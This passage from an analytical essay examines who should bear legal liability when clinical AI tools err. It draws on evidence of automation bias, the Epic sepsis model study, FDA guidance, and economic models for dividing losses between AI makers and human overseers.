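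The right figure is the one measured with the tool's error present, because the avoidable-loss function varies the clinician's conduct and holds the tool's fixed. She never had a 71% chance of correcting this tool, so using that figure would blame her for the effect on careful readers of the tool's failure to flag anything.

The readers looked slightly less closely at cancers the tool had missed, so a lawyer for the maker could object that the 39% already includes carelessness. Readers fixed their eyes on points in the image 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. These differences seem too small to explain a fall of 32 percentage points. The readers probably looked at many of the cancers and judged them differently because the tool had marked nothing. If ten experienced readers respond this way even when they know researchers are watching, it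 is hard to call the response negligent.

The figure also depends on the tool's design. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained serious errors that had been inserted deliberately. About half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, generated using three other AI models. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers all six cases, so it does not show how many more errors they caught.

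Clinicians do not always defer to AI. In a separate study from Milan, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more likely to correct a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a human, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors in a real-world trial had copied a chatbot's assessments, but an algorithm could not reliably distinguish their notes from those of doctors who had worked without the chatbot. Because results vary this much, a court should seek a figure for the particular tool and task rather than borrow one from another department.

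### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, which makes electronic health records, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis and could alert staff. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

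Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only about one in eight of which involved sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had failed to treat promptly with antibiotics. Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

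Ward staff had to respond to about seven false alerts for every correct one. Suppose a nurse dismissed an alert that turned out to be correct. A jury that knew only that the computer had warned her might judge her harshly, as Bernstein's participants judged the radiologist who missed a flagged bleed. If the jury also knew that seven alerts in eight were false, her decision would look more reasonable. Nurses had no easy way to get that figure until outside researchers tested the model. Epic and the hospitals were much better placed to measure it.

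The study examined the model's accuracy and did not track lawsuits, so it cannot show who was held liable for any harm. It does show that clinicians had the extra work of sorting the alerts, although the maker and the hospitals had chosen the model and the alert threshold.

### The first claims

Legal claims about clinical AI are only beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol, who writes on medical ethics and law. Sokol reported that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the English health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. He also reported that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had received referrals about the misuse of AI.

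A similar question about human review arose in an American case about insurance rather than treatment. Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off payment for care after hospital stays, against the advice of the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the contract claims proceed, because the insurer's documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The ruling did not settle whether the allegations were true, but it suggests that a deployer that promises a human decision may have to prove that a human made it.

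### Liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may absorb legal liability much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. The idea resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Lawton and colleagues explain how English law could produce this result even if nobody wanted it.

Under NHS England guidance, a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. A harmed patient needs less evidence for a claim against the clinician than for one against the AI system's maker, because the patient must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care but does not have to identify a defect inside an opaque system. English product liability law also appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. The clinician's employer is normally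 vicariously liable, so the patient can expect to recover compensation, but a court must still find the clinician at fault.

The clinician or her employer could then ask the maker to contribute to the compensation. They would have to prove the same difficult case against the maker that the patient avoided by suing the clinician, and the maker's contract may rule out any contribution. Lawton and colleagues expect some clinicians to respond by turning the tool off. Lawton is a doctor who heads clinical AI at a group of hospitals in Bradford, and his declaration of interests in the paper says he is "a potential liability sink".

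The argument is strongest for a clinician who can only accept the advice or start again without it. Lawton and colleagues would prefer tools that predict what each treatment would do and leave the recommendation to the clinician and patient. The clinician would then have more influence over the decision, and it would be fairer to hold her liable for it. But a wrong prediction could mislead her just as a wrong recommendation could, so the tool's maker would still need to answer for the accuracy of its predictions.

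### Contracts between hospitals and makers

A contract can also shift damages between the parties after a court has divided them. In an *indemnity clause*, one company promises to reimburse another for claims by third parties. Suppose a court orders the maker to pay 85 and the hospital to pay 15 on behalf of its radiologist. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the maker, it ends up paying all 100. The patient receives the same amount, and the judgment still records the maker's responsibility, but the maker's error costs it nothing unless it loses customers.

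The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, published a framework in October 2026 that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework criticizes these clauses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* that the AMA argues accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. This would often protect the AMA's members, since the maker usually knows more about the tool. But a doctor may be the only person who knows that a patient's history makes the advice unsuitable, and she would then be accountable under the same principle.

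Tanner also quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, who describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents. He says healthcare providers remain liable in most American states, but Utah is considering shared liability. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has bought malpractice insurance.

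### Can the clinician review the reasons?

In the US, whether software that advises health professionals counts as a medical device depends partly on whether they can check its reasoning. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, issued guidance in January 2026 under which such software is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information such as test results and published guidelines, and it must support a professional's judgment without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

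For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also identify missing or unexpected information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it and automation bias grows under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

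The haemorrhage tool analyses images, so it remains a medical device even if it gives clear reasons for its results. A program that recommends drugs from a patient's records might meet all four criteria. Its maker would then avoid the FDA's requirements for devices because a clinician can check the advice, and could cite the same fact in court to blame the clinician.

The FDA's guidance mainly concerns whether the clinician has the information and time to review the advice. Makers may sometimes need to run usability tests, but the guidance sets no minimum for how many errors clinicians must catch. The mammography readers had the images and enough time to examine them, but still missed most of the cancers that the tool had missed. Being able to review the evidence is therefore a poor substitute for a measured catch rate, and a court should not treat compliance with the guidance as proof that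 the clinician could have prevented the harm.

### Why clinicians should remain answerable

Some doctors want legal protection from AI mistakes (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Others accept that they should answer for decisions they make with AI. One physician in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* says that a psychiatrist who trusts the machine is still at fault if the patient dies, because "the doctor is still supposed to be overseeing it".

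There are good reasons for this view. The clinician can examine the patient, ask questions, and may know things the software does not. Accountability may also make her a better overseer. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch says making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias. A complete shield from responsibility would remove some of that pressure from a doctor who approves everything without reading it.

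*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that it matters who is liable, even if the patient receives compensation and the employer usually pays, because a lawsuit still harms the clinician professionally and personally. It adds that the current position gives software companies no incentive to improve their systems beyond what is profitable.

These objections concern how much liability the clinician bears. On Kiener's view, she could bear less and still owe the patient a full explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* supports Sokol's advice that clinicians should be able to give reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation beyond the fact that the system produced it, and should record those reasons. A doctor could then use the record to show that she had considered correct advice before rejecting it, or that she had other reasons for following advice that proved wrong.

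Such notes take time, and a radiologist with forty scans waiting can't write one for each. The hospital could require them only when she disagrees with the tool, but then she could avoid the extra work by accepting its advice.

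## Which rules give makers and overseers reason to build good oversight?

Liability rules change how makers and overseers behave before anyone is hurt, because both learn which conduct will cost them money and adjust. A division of responsibility that looks fair after one accident can therefore make another more likely.

### A model with two choices

Suppose the maker chooses a level of precaution $x$ and the overseer a level of attention $y$, each between 0 and 1. A loss of 100 occurs with probability $(1-x)(1-y)$. Precaution costs the maker $100x^2$ and attention costs the overseer $100y^2$, so the first improvements are cheap and the last ones expensive. The total cost is

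$$100(1-x)(1-y)+100x^2+100y^2$$

More precaution is worthwhile until its extra cost, $200x$, equals the extra loss it avoids, $100(1-y)$. The same holds for attention with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. Both conditions hold when $x$ and $y$ are 1/3. The expected loss is then 44.4 and the two parties together spend 22.2 on care, for a total of 66.7.

The AI system makes no choices in this model. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives a reason for leaving it out: accountability works by making an actor's future depend on their present decisions, and it does not automatically transfer to a system with no stake in the outcome.

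If each party minimises its own costs, five rules give the following results:

| Rule | Precaution | Attention | Total cost | Collected per 100 of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1/5 | 1/5 | 72 | 100 |
| Maker pays everything | 1/2 | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Overseer pays everything | 0 | 1/2 | 75 | 100 |
| Each pays the full loss | 1/3 | 1/3 | 66.7 | 200 |
| Maker pays, unless attention was below 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 66.7 | 100 |

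Under an equal split, each party pays the whole cost of its own care but receives only half the benefit, so both take too little care. They spend 8 on care instead of 22.2, and the expected loss rises to 64. No other fixed split does better. Moving away from an equal split makes one party more careful and the other less so, and when one party bears everything, the total reaches 75.

### Why sharing one loss weakens both parties

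This is an instance of a general result about teams. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied people who produce something together when each is tempted to let the others do the work. In the problem as Border (2004) describes it in *Moral hazard in teams*, members can observe the total output but not each other's effort. Each member puts in the right effort only if they gain the full value of any extra effort they make. With two members, the shares of each extra unit would have to add up to 200%, but only 100% is available. Holmstrom concluded that somebody outside the team has to run a scheme whose payments do not balance.

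Charging each party the full loss gives both the right incentives, but it collects 200 for a loss of 100, and someone must keep the surplus. If the victim keeps it, accidents become profitable for victims. The state could keep it instead, as under a rule that Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson proposed in 1991. Under that rule, each wrongdoer pays the difference between the actual harm and the harm that would have occurred if that wrongdoer had been inactive, and the state takes any surplus as a fine (van Velthoven and van Wijck, 2009, *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation*).

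Double payment also gives the maker and overseer a strong shared interest in hiding accidents, because together they lose 200 whenever one is discovered. And it may lead a maker to withdraw a system that does more good than harm, because the payments exceed the harm.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, analysed a balanced "massacre" contract that punishes everyone except one member when output is low. If the members dislike risk, it can produce the right effort in more circumstances than any other balanced contract. A court could hardly copy it, since it would have to excuse one party regardless of that party's conduct.

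### Making the maker pay unless the overseer was careless

The last rule in the table avoids Holmstrom's problem because the court observes both the accident and whether the overseer's attention reached 1/3. The maker pays the whole loss if it did, and the overseer pays otherwise. Meeting the standard costs her 11.1, while falling just short would add an expected liability of about 44, so she meets it. The maker therefore expects to pay for every accident and also takes the right precautions.

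William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1980 that when the law holds several potential injurers to a proper standard of care, each does best to meet it if they expect the others to. But a party that can escape liability by meeting a standard has no reason to do anything the standard leaves out. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, therefore propose that the manufacturer should pay when nobody was negligent, a rule they call *manufacturer residual liability*.

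The argument for making manufacturers pay for every accident that was nobody's fault rests on what courts can judge. A court can often tell whether an operator ignored an alert or skipped maintenance, but it can rarely tell how much research a manufacturer should have done to make a safer algorithm, so it can't set a useful standard for that research. Under this rule, the court doesn't need to set one, because the manufacturer will keep investing as long as another dollar of research avoids at least a dollar of harm. The rule also works when buyers can't tell which machine is safer, because expected liability raises the price of the more dangerous one.

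Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that operators who meet the standard pay nothing, so they use the machine too much. A hospital might run the haemorrhage tool on patients who hardly need a scan. The proposed remedy is a fee for each use equal to the expected liability, which would be 44.4 in the model. Makers can easily count uses. If operators bore the residual liability instead, they would struggle to pass it back to the maker because software quality is hard to observe.

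The rule also depends on overseers meeting the standard. People who watch a reliable system for hours will sometimes lapse whatever the penalty. Suppose half of all overseers are inattentive and the other half meet the standard. The maker then pays only when it is paired with an attentive overseer, so it cuts its precaution from 1/3 to 1/6. It should raise its precaution to 5/12, because fewer overseers are catching its errors. The total cost is 77.8, when 71.5 was possible.

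Most of this problem goes away if the overseer pays only for the extra loss her lapse caused, and the maker pays for the loss that would have occurred even with a competent overseer. Under this *lapse-only rule*, the two payments still add up to the loss, and both parties still choose 1/3 when both respond to incentives. When half the overseers lapse regardless of incentives, the maker keeps its precaution at 1/3 and the total cost is 72.2. However, the court has to estimate how much difference the overseer's attention would have made, which is harder than deciding whether she was attentive.

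### An overseer who cannot pay

A penalty has little effect on someone who has nothing to pay it with. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof" problem in 1986. A person with savings of 10 who faces a liability of 100 can lose only 10, so they take only as much care as a liability of 10 would justify.

In the model, a limit on what the overseer can pay can make an otherwise perfect rule fail. Suppose she can pay at most 10, and the maker owes nothing whenever she falls below the standard. Meeting the standard costs her 11.1, more than she could lose, so she gives the system little attention. The maker knows it will never have to pay, so it takes no precautions. The total cost rises from 66.7 to about 95, higher than under any rule in the table, and victims go largely uncompensated.

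The remedy is to make somebody else pay what she can't. Guerra and colleagues contrast their rule with an earlier proposal by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, who would make manufacturers pay when a product's user harms someone and can't pay the damages. If the maker owes the other 90, it raises its precaution to about 0.44 and the total cost falls to about 74. The overseer is still not very attentive. An employer who is liable for her negligence can do better, because it can train her, check her work and replace her, none of which depends on her savings.

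### Findings that seem to conflict

Dividing harm by the Shapley value makes people careful in the situations economists have studied, but in the different situations computer scientists have studied, someone can get more blame for doing better.

In *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, Lando and Schweizer (2021) assume that the injurers act at the same time, that the law sets the right standard of care, and that anyone who meets it pays nothing. In their example, two firms may pollute a river. If only one pollutes, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each fish is worth 1, and preventing the pollution costs each firm 49. Having both firms prevent it, at a total cost of 98, is better than losing 100 fish.

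A but-for rule can fail here. If both firms pollute, each can point out that 70 fish would have died anyway, so each owes only 30. That is cheaper than spending 49 to stop, so both go on polluting. Landes and Posner had noticed that two careful firms would have no reason to change, but missed that the same might be true of two careless firms. Under the Shapley value, each firm owes 50, the average of 70 and 30, so each prefers to spend 49 and stop.

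Lando and Schweizer show that any such rule works if the payments always cover the harm caused by negligence. A firm can always escape liability by taking due care, so in equilibrium its spending on care plus its damages cannot exceed the cost of due care. Because damages cover the additional harm, adding this up over all firms shows that the total cost cannot exceed the lowest possible total. The NESS test meets the condition because the victim can recover everything lost through negligence from at least one party.

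In the case of the missed haemorrhage, the but-for rule avoids this problem because the separate claims add up to more than the loss. The rule fails when either poor training or compressed images alone would have been enough to cause the error.

Van Velthoven and van Wijck study proportional shares, whose effect depends on whether risks add. Suppose a disease has a background risk of 2%, one factory adds 3 percentage points and another adds 5. When someone falls ill at a cost of 100, the factories pay 30 and 50, and the victim bears the remaining 20. The first factory therefore expects to pay 3 for each person exposed, which is exactly the harm it adds, whatever the other factory does. Two screening tools that read different scans fit this pattern, but a tool and the person who checks it do not, because harm occurs only if the tool makes an error and the person misses it. Proportional payments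 can still lead both parties to take proper care in such cases, but only if they act independently and simultaneously and a third party, like Holmstrom's outsider, absorbs any surplus or shortfall. When one party acts after the other, the result is not always efficient.

Triantafyllou and colleagues, by contrast, study agents who cannot be excused by meeting a standard of care, so sensibly overriding a wrong recommendation could raise the doctor's Shapley share. Under a negligence rule, the Shapley value would have divided the loss only among careless agents.

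Lando and Schweizer's guarantee does not automatically apply to an overseer, because she usually acts second. They observe that when people act in sequence, the legal standard for each act depends on the circumstances at the time. The doctor's standard therefore has to depend on what she could see. Due care meant overriding the recommendation if it was visibly wrong and trusting it if nothing revealed the error.

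### What a better screen is worth to the maker

Guerra and colleagues assume that research into safer robots makes human care less effective, because the machine replaces the person. But the maker decides how good the interface is, and a better interface makes human care more effective, because overseers catch more errors with the same attention.

We can add this to the model by letting $q$ be the quality of the interface and changing the expected loss to $100(1-x)(1-qy)$. With a perfect interface, $q$ is 1 and the lowest total cost is 66.7, as before. If $q$ is 0.3, the lowest total cost is 74.4, so the better interface is worth 7.8 to society. If the maker pays for everything, the overseer ignores the interface, so improving it does not reduce the expected loss. The maker's costs are 75 either way, and it has no reason to supply the better interface. Under residual liability with an attention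 standard of 1/3, supplying it lowers the maker's costs from 69.8 to 55.6.

Many overseers do pay some attention without any threat of liability. Suppose an AI system has made an error that will cause a loss of 100, and the overseer is attentive in half of such cases. The maker can fit an override that nobody could use in time, a poor screen that lets an attentive person catch 30% of errors, or a good one that lets her catch 80%. On average, it pays the following for each error:

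| Rule | Unusable override | 30% screen | 80% screen | Saved by replacing the unusable override with the 80% screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker pays everything | 100 | 85 | 60 | 40 |
| Equal split | 50 | 42.5 | 30 | 20 |
| Shapley value, measured catch rate | 100 | 77.5 | 40 | 60 |
| Shapley value, override assumed to work | 50 | 42.5 | 30 | 20 |
| Maker pays unless she was inattentive | 50 | 35 | 10 | 40 |
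| Lapse-only rule | 100 | 70 | 20 | 80 |
| Maker pays nothing if an override existed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The good screen reduces the average loss by 40. An equal split gives the maker only half of that benefit. The Shapley value with measured catch rates gives the maker more than the whole benefit, because a better screen also increases the overseer's share of responsibility when she does not look. The lapse-only rule rewards the maker most, for the same reason.

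If courts assume that an available override would have worked, a maker pays 50 instead of 100 for an unusable one. The last rule in the table is worse because it fully excuses a maker that installs a button, even a useless one, so the maker has no reason to take precautions either. In the original model, a maker that bears every loss chooses a precaution of 1/2, for a total cost of 75. If a useless button excuses it, its precaution falls to zero and the total cost rises to 100. The Uber test car's alert, 0.2 seconds before impact, would count as a warning under a rule like that.

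The lapse-only rule rewards the maker strongly for improving the screen, but at the overseer's expense. An overseer who is inattentive half the time pays an average of 15 per error with the poor screen and 40 with the good one, so she might reasonably prefer the poor one. Her employer will be less inclined to resist the better screen if it also benefits from fewer injured patients, or if the maker shares the savings through a lower price.

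A well-designed interface can also reduce the effort of checking an AI system's work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), groups of computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as looking for the system's typical mistakes and concentrating on borderline grades. An interface that showed them where to find these mistakes and borderline grades would have reduced both the effort and the number of missed errors.

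### Overriding too often, or never

So far, more attention has always been better. But an attentive overseer still has to decide whether to intervene, and a rule can give her an incentive to choose wrongly.

Suppose a clinician loses 100 by accepting a wrong output from an AI system and 20 by overriding a correct one, through delay or an unnecessary procedure. She should override when the chance of an error is more than 1 in 6. But if she is held responsible for all the harm from errors she accepts and only a quarter of the harm from needless overrides, because few patients ever learn that an override was needless, she will override whenever the chance of an error is above about 5%. When that chance is 10%, this *defensive overriding* causes an expected loss of 18, compared with 10 from accepting the output.

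The opposite bias leads to rubber-stamping. If agreeing with the AI protects the overseer, so that she bears only a tenth of the loss from accepting errors but all the harm from needless overrides, she will accept an output unless it is more than two-thirds likely to be wrong. To prevent this, her penalty for each mistake has to be proportional to the loss it causes. Equal penalties would not work, because the two mistakes do different amounts of harm.

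The best field evidence that people respond this way comes from tennis. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened after 2006, when players gained the right to challenge a line call and have the Hawk-Eye camera system overturn it in front of the crowd. The data covered 698 men's singles matches, 109 of them from before the change. Hawk-Eye recorded where the ball landed in both periods, so the researchers could identify mistakes that nobody challenged.

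When the system overturns a wrong "in" call, the point is usually settled. A wrong "out" call is more awkward for officials because play has already stopped, and the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. Under review, officials avoided wrong "out" calls, which fell by 4.1 percentage points among balls landing up to 20 mm inside the line, but their wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 points among balls landing up to 20 mm outside it. Within a match, officials also shifted their close calls away from whichever mistake the system had just exposed.

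Overall accuracy hardly changed. The error rate within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Officials showed no sign of relaxing because the system would correct them, and there was little evidence that the prospect of public correction made them much better.

Here a machine checks people, rather than the reverse, and the penalty is embarrassment instead of damages. Tournaments also did not adopt the system at random, and the estimates become less precise when Almog and colleagues compare only events that took place both with and without it. The finding is still relevant to overseers, because it distinguishes between a penalty making people look harder and a penalty changing which mistake they prefer. A regulator that counts only the mistakes it penalises could see fewer of them and wrongly conclude that people are looking harder.

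Almog and colleagues also cite research on American judges, who granted bail differently when an algorithm recommended leniency, even though the information about risk was the same. This fits the idea that following a recommendation partly protects people from blame. Reviewing a random sample of the cases in which an overseer agreed with the algorithm, as well as those in which she overrode it, would weaken that protection.

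### What makers record and disclose

These rules depend on evidence and affect who collects it. Guerra and colleagues point out that a maker with residual liability gains by proving that the operator was negligent, so it will install black boxes, cameras and decision logs. They see this as an advantage over ordinary accidents, because the maker can document an operator's conduct far better than a victim can.

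A maker has less reason to document its own system if it escapes liability whenever the radiologist was inattentive. It then only has to show that she looked away, which a camera can record. Under the lapse-only rule, the maker must also show how many bleeds she would have found by looking. A camera can't show that, so the maker has a reason to test its interface on real people.

A court's default assumption about whether oversight would have worked matters more than the duty to keep records. If the court assumes that an override would have worked unless proven otherwise, a maker that measured a catch rate of 30% would hurt its case by disclosing the figure, and would do better not to measure it. If the court instead assumes that attention would have caught nothing, the same maker reduces its liability by disclosing the test. This second assumption also protects the overseer from uncertainty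 she did not create.

A maker could still test its screen on well-rested volunteers who know that errors are coming. The resulting figure should count only for similar conditions, so the hospital would have to repeat the test with its own staff and workload. Recording everything an overseer does also has a drawback. Almog and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see their reliance on it.

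### Four axioms for oversight

Management researchers have reached a similar view of incentives without a formal model. In *Taming artificial intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) argue that control enables people to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do so, so the two should go together. They say control requires being able to influence the system, understand what it is doing and predict what it will do next. When a system becomes too complex for users to control, they think accountability should move to the developers, and to senior management if management pushes them beyond what they can control.

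Grote and colleagues want the parties to negotiate this alignment throughout the system's life. That may work between a large hospital and its supplier. It is less promising for a radiologist with no bargaining power, since the party in control can use the same negotiation to pass accountability to her. Some requirements should therefore hold whatever the parties agree, and four candidates follow from the evidence so far:

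- *Usable control.* An overseer's share may not exceed the loss that a competent person would have avoided with the same screen, information and time.
- *No unavoidable responsibility.* She must have some course of action, from the start, that is sure to leave her with no share.
- *Performance monotonicity for overseers.* She never pays more for an action that gives an equal or better result.
- *Designer pays.* If a control is unusable, the loss that it therefore fails to prevent falls on whoever designed it.

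The first needs a test of what counts as usable. Faas and colleagues report four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over her own conduct (which she may lack if exhausted, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. The maker mostly determines the first two, and the employer has a large influence on the third. Only her intention is largely up to her, and it is the condition that a penalty can most readily improve.

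| Rule | Usable control | No unavoidable responsibility | Performance monotonicity for overseers | Designer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | No | No | Yes | No |
| Overseer pays everything | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shapley value, measured catch rate | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maker pays everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lapse-only rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Shapley value fails the first three in the case of the doctor who receives a wrong recommendation. Her share is 20 if she trusts the recommendation and 30 if she overrides it, although by then she can do nothing better. The Shapley value does well in the simpler case of the missed haemorrhage, where her share of 15 is below the limit of 30 and full attention would have reduced it to zero.

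A rule that makes the maker pay for every loss satisfies all four axioms but gives an overseer no legal reason to look at the screen. The axioms protect her from unfair blame, and this rule assigns her no blame at all. A good rule must therefore also ensure that a lapse that increases the expected loss costs someone who can prevent it.

The lapse-only rule meets this requirement too. If the doctor could have recognised that the recommendation was wrong, she pays 40 for trusting it and nothing for overriding it, and the AI side pays 60 either way. The impossibility theorem still applies, because the rule abandons symmetry and guarantees performance monotonicity only for the overseer, so the maker can pay more after improving a result. Suppose the maker's software partly repairs a fault and in doing so locks out a technician who could have repaired it completely. The maker then pays for the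 remaining damage. If the software had left the fault alone and the technician had ignored it, the technician would have paid. Charging the maker seems reasonable here, because its software took away a control that worked.

Giving up symmetry is harder to defend in the original example. Either party could have avoided 30 of the loss, but the lapse-only rule charges all 30 to the overseer, twice her Shapley share. The argument for the rule is that if she paid only half of what her lapse costs, damages would give her only half as much reason to avoid it. But overseers usually have other reasons to be careful. A radiologist also cares about her patients, her licence and her job, so a court could charge her less without making her much less attentive. The maker would then have to pay more, or the patient would receive less compensation.

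Whoever pays the scan reader's share should also have some influence over her working conditions. If the hospital gives her so many scans that the same attention takes four times the effort, the best level of attention in the model falls from 1/3 to 1/15, the maker's precaution should rise to 7/15, and the lowest possible total cost rises from 66.7 to 73.3. A court that still demanded attention of 1/3 would require 44.4 in effort from her instead of 11.1, so that the hospital could have more scans read in an hour. If the hospital has to pay for her lapses, and the court judges them by what a competent reader could do with that workload, someone must also pay for the extra loss from overloading her. The designer-pays axiom assigns that loss to the hospital if we treat it as the designer of her working day.
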